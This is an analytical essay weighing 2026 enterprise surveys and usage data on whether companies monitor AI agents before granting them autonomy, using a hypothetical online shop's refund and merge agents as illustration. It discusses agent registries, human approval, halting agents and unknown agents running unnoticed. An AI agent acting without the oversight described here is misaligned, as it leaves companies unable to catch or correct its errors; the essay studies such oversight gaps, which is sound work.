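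SecureWorld also reports that a security or governance review had delayed or stopped a deployment at 67.8% of organisations, but that only 2.5% had paused deployment over risk or governance concerns. Meanwhile, 46% were scaling agents across departments and 31% were moving prototypes into production. Barriers therefore seem to delay or stop individual projects far more often than they stop a company's use of agents. The 2.5% is probably too low for companies in general, because EMA surveyed only organisations that were deploying or evaluating agents, which excludes any that had given up on them.

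A missing control doesn't necessarily stop a project either. In BetaNews' *Rapid adoption of agentic AI runs ahead of security readiness*, Ken Buckler, a research director at EMA, says a significant number of organisations deployed agents before they had a written security policy for agent identities.

Surveys of stalled pilots also don't cover what happens after launch. An agent can reach production on schedule and still need a person to approve every deletion.

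Money is the main rival explanation for the stalls. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* argues that uncertain returns keep companies in pilot mode, because most can't justify production beyond narrow efficiency gains. EMA questioned IT and security leaders, who are more likely to notice security problems. Both explanations can apply to one pilot. If the merge agent would save the shop $10,000 a year but needs $15,000 of new access controls, the security chief may report that security stopped it, and the finance director may say it wasn't worth the money.

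## Does autonomy follow monitoring in practice?

Stalled projects fit CSA's picture of companies that wait to grant agents autonomy until they can oversee them. If most companies did this, hardly any would let unmonitored agents act alone. Several surveys from 2026 allow a rough check, although none recorded whether each company introduced monitoring or autonomy first.

### How much autonomy companies say they grant

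The Cloud Security Alliance found in the Token Security survey that 53% of respondents let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and 13% had fully autonomous agents. In total, 66% had agents that did at least some work without approval.

Business managers reported something similar about a much wider range of software. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* describes a survey, reported in November 2026, that the research firm Vanson Bourne ran for the technology consultancy Avanade. The 3,600 respondents were business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For each of five kinds of AI, more than half said their teams' systems can act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval, ranging from 54% for tools that write text or code to 59% for chatbots and virtual agents.

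Many of these systems aren't agents. One of the five kinds is robotic process automation, which repeats fixed steps. Companies buy it so that nobody has to review each step, yet its share was only 56%. The five shares are so close together that some respondents may have given the same general impression of their company's AI for all five kinds.

Two surveys of senior executives suggest different levels of autonomy for agents. In July and August 2026, EY and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 leaders of organisations that use agents. In 41% of the organisations, agents could make or approve material business decisions, such as starting financial transactions (21%) and signing and executing contracts (19%). Express Computer's *Genpact and HFS Research* reports on a survey of 545 senior executives for Genpact, a business services company. Nearly 80% of their organisations ran agents in supervised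 modes, with people keeping the final say over most actions, and only 22% were comfortable granting broad autonomy.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | Fully autonomous agents | 13% |
| Genpact | 545 senior executives | Being comfortable with broad autonomy | 22% |
| EY, July and August | 1,754 senior leaders at organisations using agents | Agents make or approve material decisions | 41% |
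| Avanade | 3,600 business decision-makers | AI acts within rules without routine review, or needs no approval | 54–59% |
| Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | Agents act alone on at least some tasks | 66% |

Much of the spread arises because the surveys ask different questions. At the online shop, the refund agent pays up to $50 on its own, while the merge agent needs Nora's approval for every deletion. The shop would be among Token Security's 53%, and a manager could truthfully answer "yes" to Avanade's question. The shop's answer to EY would depend on whether a $50 refund is a material decision. If the merge agent takes most of the actions, the shop also belongs to Genpact's 80%. The same company could therefore count as autonomous in three surveys and supervised in the fourth.

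The surveys also differ in who answered them. Security staff usually know what an agent's account can reach, but they may not know that the support team has stopped checking small refunds. The support manager knows about that change but may not know that the payment system still blocks unusual refunds. Avanade's respondents reported on their own teams, so their answers show what managers believe is running.

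It is likely that most companies in these samples let some software act without case-by-case approval, and that few give agents unrestricted autonomy.

### How many companies deploy agents without monitoring them

CSA published separate totals for agents in production and for registries, but not the share of companies that had one without the other. The totals still set a minimum. If a share $a$ of organisations have agents in production and a share $r$ have a real-time registry, the share with production agents and no such registry is at least $a - r$. That minimum assumes that every real-time registry belongs to a company with agents in production. For the Strata survey,

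$$0.40 - 0.21 = 0.19, \qquad \frac{0.19}{0.40} \approx 48\%$$

At least 19% of all organisations, or nearly half of those with agents in production, were running production agents without a real-time registry. The true share is probably higher, since some registries must belong to companies still running pilots. If registries were equally common at every stage, 79% of the companies with production agents would lack one. Companies in production have more reason to build a registry, so the share of them without one is probably between 48% and 79%.

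The subtraction is valid only if both percentages refer to the same group. The Cloud Security Alliance gives both as shares of organisations but doesn't state how many respondents answered each question. Companies without agents must also have been asked the deployment question, because 19% were still planning. If only the 71% with agents in production or in tests were asked the registry question, then about 15% of all organisations had real-time registries, and the estimated minimum of 19% is too low and should be 25%. Sampling error could also move the 19% minimum by 5 to 9 points in either direction.

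The result depends heavily on the word "real-time". More organisations had some kind of registry (53%) than had agents in production (40%). If any registry counts, the minimum falls to zero, because every company with production agents might have had at least a spreadsheet.

An agent in production may also have no autonomy at all, so the Strata figures show deployment without monitoring rather than autonomy without it. The Token Security survey comes closer. There, 66% let agents act alone on some tasks and 82% had discovered unknown agents in the past year. Since

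$$66 + 82 - 100 = 48$$

at least 48% of respondents did both. Some of them may have found the unknown agents with a good scanner before they removed any approvals. But at many of these companies, people were probably granting autonomy to known agents while others ran unnoticed.

In EY's survey of 1,754 leaders, 41% of organisations delegated material decisions to agents. Only 6% reported that they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect their errors and recover from them, which EY calls an agentic chain of control. Even if all of that 6% were among the 41%, the remaining 35% of organisations, or 85% of those that delegated material decisions, did so without all three capabilities.

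Every organisation that delegated material decisions could, again, have met a looser standard. Live monitoring covered most or all agents at 52% of EY's organisations, and 65% could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access. Both shares exceed the 41% that delegated such decisions. EY's full standard is also oddly strict, because a bank would fail it if it closely monitored its three agents with access to money but ignored forty that search documents.

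In September, EY (2026) announced another survey under a headline about autonomous AI outpacing oversight. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) summarises the results from 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies valued above $1 billion. Of these, 98% had a formal AI governance policy and 91% were piloting or deploying agents, but 26% could not detect unauthorised agents in their own systems. At least 17% were therefore piloting or deploying agents without being able to detect unauthorised ones. Almost all of that 17% must have had a policy, so having one is weak evidence of monitoring.

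These calculations rule out a strict version of CSA's account, in which no company grants autonomy before it has complete oversight, but not a weaker version, in which companies grant autonomy once they have some monitoring and consider it enough.

### Whether better monitoring goes with more autonomy

If companies wait for monitoring before they grant autonomy, those that have it should grant more. EY found that 54% of organisations with its full chain of control trusted agents to carry out financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33% of other organisations. For regulatory filings, the shares were 46% and 24%.

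The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the better-monitored group is very small. About 3% of the organisations surveyed had the full chain and trusted agents with transactions ($0.06 \times 0.54$), while about 31% trusted agents with transactions but lacked the full chain ($0.94 \times 0.33$). Good monitoring seems to make companies more willing to grant autonomy, but roughly nine in ten of the organisations that trusted agents with transactions did so without the full chain.

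EY describes the link only as a correlation. A company might build monitoring and then trust its agents more, or it might let agents make payments and then buy monitoring out of worry. Optimism alone could also explain the pattern, because an executive who thinks well of her company's technology may both rate its monitoring highly and trust its agents. EY didn't check whether the controls worked. The question about transactions also measured trust rather than practice, since only 21% of organisations let agents start transactions.

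IBM surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives, in 33 countries according to People Matters' *67% CIOs and CTOs held accountable for AI systems*, and found that organisations with controls built into their AI systems had 25% fewer incidents than those relying mainly on manual governance. IT-Online's *AI control gap widens as enterprise deployment scales* (2026) adds that the organisations with built-in controls also deployed 16 times as many agents and had 18% higher operating margins.

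The 25% is hard to interpret alongside the 16. If it refers to all of an organisation's incidents, the rate per agent was

$$\frac{0.75}{16} \approx 0.047$$

of the other group's, or about 95% lower. It seems unlikely that controls alone did this, and the larger fleets may contain many simple agents that rarely cause trouble. If the 25% is already a rate per agent, organisations with built-in controls had about 12 times as many incidents in total, which is a much less attractive result for a company deciding whether to expand.

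IBM's definition of an incident may also favour automated controls, because it covers only unintended or harmful events that required human correction. For example, a wrong refund counts if a clerk catches it by hand, but not if the shop's payment system refuses it automatically. Part of the 25% could therefore reflect who corrected the error. Better monitoring would have the opposite effect on the figure, since it reveals more incidents.

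Cause and effect may also run in reverse. A company whose first agents caused little trouble has reason to deploy more of them, and with hundreds of agents it can no longer rely on manual checks, so it automates them. It would then have few incidents, many agents and built-in controls, although the controls came last. Another possible explanation, given the higher margins, is that well-run, profitable companies can afford good engineers, who build both better agents and better controls. IBM also sells software for governing AI. Its advice may still be right, but the comparison doesn't show that adding controls would cut a company's incidents by a quarter.

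### VentureBeat's July and August surveys

Autonomy can also fall. The technology news site VentureBeat asks companies whether they let agents put changes to code or systems into live use based on automated tests, without human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents allowed this or were building towards it within a year in July 2026, compared with 56% in August. Over the same month, the share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

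The 56% includes both current practice and plans. In August, 32% already allowed unreviewed changes for specific low-risk agents or types of change, and another 24% were building towards it. If the drop came mainly from the second group, companies shelved plans rather than reducing the autonomy of agents already in use.

The August sample had 140 respondents. Some 16% of them had no autonomous agents, so the 56% rests on about 118 people. The mix of respondents changed as well, with final decision-makers on AI purchases making up 53% of the August sample and 44% of the July one. But this can't explain the fall, because final decision-makers were the more enthusiastic group. Their own share fell from 88% to 61%. For the total to be 56%, the share among everyone else in August must have been about 50%. With July's mix, the August result would have been

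$$0.44 \times 61 + 0.56 \times 50 \approx 55\%$$

so the change in mix raised the August figure by about a point. (This assumes that final decision-makers were as common among respondents with agents as in the whole sample.)

Other differences between the samples could matter more. Both consisted of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and different people answered each time. The two groups may have been quite unlike each other, since the share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in a month. The August survey probably reached more of OpenAI's customers, as it would be remarkable for that many large organisations to adopt a tool in four weeks. Plumb instead reads the rise as growing adoption at a time when trust was falling.

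With the June survey included, July looks like a peak. Okoone's *Enterprise AI faces an evaluation gap* reports that in June, 66% of 157 respondents allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards them, while only 5% fully trusted the automated tests. If the 66% covers everyone surveyed, the comparable August figure is 47%, because the 56% excludes organisations without autonomous agents. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* adds that the share with full trust nearly tripled between June and July. The results vary so much from month to month that it would take several more survey waves to establish a trend.

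Companies would have had good reason to become more cautious. Among August respondents whose organisations test agents before release, 61% had seen at least one agent or other language-model feature pass the tests and then fail in front of a customer in the past year. In June the share was already half, according to Machine Learning Times. But Plumb says the data don't establish why companies became more cautious. To link the failures to the change, VentureBeat would have to show that the companies with failures were the ones that restored human review. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development can't explain the change, because he published it in September, after the August survey.

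If the fall is real, it goes against the idea that autonomy rises steadily as tools for checking agents improve. But tests before release differ from monitoring, since only someone watching live refunds would notice the shop's agent paying the wrong customer.

### What users and developers do

Usage records avoid some of the problems of surveys. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed how people used its coding agent, Claude Code. In about 20% of sessions, new users let the agent carry out all its actions without asking for approval. Users with around 750 previous sessions did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

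Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise: with experience, they stop approving each step and instead let the agent run, stepping in when something looks wrong. If so, autonomy and monitoring grow together. But someone who no longer sees approval prompts has to interrupt to correct the agent, so more interruptions don't necessarily mean closer attention. People who disliked giving the agent freedom may also have stopped using it before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group of users.

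A programmer also sees her agent's work as it happens and can usually undo it, whereas a company's head of support may not see a refund an agent issued until the customer complains. Anthropic later made an automated check the default in place of most prompts, so a company's programmers may now give the agent more freedom without anyone at the company deciding that they should.

Studies of working agents suggest that developers give them little autonomy. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and conducted 20 detailed case studies. They found that 68% of production agents carry out at most ten steps before a person has to intervene, and 74% depend mainly on people to evaluate them. Developers apparently limit autonomy by building simple agents, which they can do without a registry or a trace.

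An agent can still do harm within ten steps. The refund agent only needs to read a ticket, look up an order and pay, so it could send money to the wrong person while staying well below the limit. The study also predates most of the 2026 surveys, and newer models can manage longer tasks, so developers may have relaxed the limit since.

### Three accounts of the order

CSA's account, that monitoring comes first, matches much of the advice companies receive. Fierce Network's *AI governance gap widens as enterprises race to deploy agentic AI* reports IBM's rule that a company shouldn't deploy an agent unless the agent is registered, has an owner, and can be observed and stopped. Help Net Security's *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (2026) reports that AWS, after interviewing 154 executives at 128 organisations, again advised companies to widen agents' autonomy gradually.

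Some companies do wait for governance before deploying. IT-Online's *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (2026) reports on an IBM survey of more than 3,200 senior executives in Europe and the Middle East. When deployment outpaces governance, a third delay deployment until governance is ready, while 56% press ahead within agreed risk limits. Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (2026) reports on a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software. In that survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations encourage the use of agents with defined oversight and controls in place, and 40% said theirs encourage it while controls are still developing.

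On these figures, waiting is common but far from universal. The 56% are hard to classify because "agreed risk limits" might exist only on paper. But a company that enforces a $50 cap on refunds has put a control in place before granting autonomy, even if its registry is unfinished.

A less flattering account is that companies grant autonomy first and add controls after something goes wrong. There is decent evidence for the first half. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that 47% of decision-makers in EY's September survey knew that their organisation had bypassed governance processes to deploy AI faster. AWS's interviews suggest that some teams stop asking for permission when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for a review. Among the companies in Avanade's survey that had deployed or scaled AI quickly, 25% reported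 losing visibility, control or track of agents' permissions.

In IBM's survey of Europe and the Middle East, 80% of executives said an AI incident had reached their board or top management in the past year, but only 40% of those organisations, or about a third of all those surveyed, changed a governance policy or framework in response. Others may have responded without changing a policy, for instance by revoking an agent's access, so the 40% probably understates how often companies learn from incidents.

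VentureBeat's July results fit this account less well. According to the headline of its report, companies whose agents had passed a test and then failed were the most likely to remove people from the loop. Autonomy may have caused the failures, since agents that do more work unreviewed have more chances to fail in front of a customer, so the result doesn't show that failures make companies bolder. But if failures reliably led companies to restore human review, the companies that had experienced them should have been more cautious than the rest.

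Companies could also increase autonomy and monitoring together, one task at a time, and would then look both autonomous and supervised in a survey. This would explain why the most common answer in the Token Security survey was autonomy for low-risk tasks only. It also fits EY's finding that 83% of organisations use agents for low-risk internal work and 60% for tasks involving customers, but only 21% let them start financial transactions. Similarly, the 32% reported by VentureBeat allowed unreviewed changes only for specific low-risk agents or changes.

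GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents While Governance Struggles* describes a similar pattern. Companies that reported better results from agents often began with lower-risk uses and built up governance at the same time. The same doubt applies as with IBM's claim, since a cautious company may succeed for reasons that have little to do with its governance.

Of the three accounts, growth by task fits the evidence on autonomy best. There is much less evidence that monitoring keeps up with autonomy. Companies clearly separate risky tasks from safe ones, but they could do this by instinct, without being able to see what their agents do on either. EY's figures suggest that many are in this position. Although 62% said capable human judgment covers most or all of their agents, only 23% apply it consistently to every agent. In Avanade's survey, 87% said their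 organisation needs a more effective way to approve, monitor and control AI, and 87% also wanted faster authorisation. Most respondents must therefore want both, so most companies probably see monitoring and speed as problems to solve together, whatever order the guidance recommends.

### What following the same companies would show

Surveying each company once can show which companies have monitoring and which have autonomous agents, but not which of the two came first. A hypothetical sample of 100 companies illustrates the problem.

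| | Agents act alone | People approve actions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring in place | 30 | 20 |
| No monitoring | 25 | 25 |

The table doesn't show whether the 30 companies with both monitoring and autonomy built monitoring first or granted autonomy first. The 25 with autonomy but no monitoring show that some companies don't wait for monitoring, though they may or may not add it later. Asking respondents to recall the order would help a little, but security chiefs would probably be reluctant to report that monitoring came second.

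If researchers returned to the same 100 companies a year later, the 25 that started with neither monitoring nor autonomy would best show which usually comes first. Suppose nine of them now let agents act alone without monitoring, three have monitoring but still require approval, and 13 haven't changed. Then autonomy usually came first among the companies that changed. The companies that started with only one of the two would show how often each leads to the other. If 10 of the 20 with only monitoring went on to grant autonomy, but only 5 of the 25 with only autonomy went on to build monitoring, then monitoring leads to autonomy more often than the reverse. Both findings could be true at once, and researchers couldn't learn either from a single survey.

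VentureBeat's monthly survey waves can't track changes at individual companies, because each wave has new respondents. If half the companies in a market tightened their rules and the other half relaxed them, the totals could stay the same. The totals could also move because the sample changed, even if no company had changed its rules.

A yearly interval would still be too long to show which change came first at some companies. If a company built a registry in March and removed approvals in May, the next round would record both changes at once, and the researchers would have to ask for dates. Companies' records already contain many of these dates, such as when an agent got its credentials, when its actions first appeared in a log and when someone raised its limit. Researchers could use them to reconstruct the order without waiting a year. But companies with the worst monitoring would have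 the fewest records to share, so the sample would lean towards the careful ones. Companies that had a serious incident might also drop out before the second round.

Researchers would also have to follow individual agents, because a company may not introduce monitoring and autonomy in the same order for each one. The shop let its website tester run unwatched from the first night because the sandbox made that safe. It logged the refund agent's actions for months before letting it pay anyone without a clerk. The shop may also have an assistant in the sales team that has been answering customers since spring and will be missing from the data until somebody finds it.
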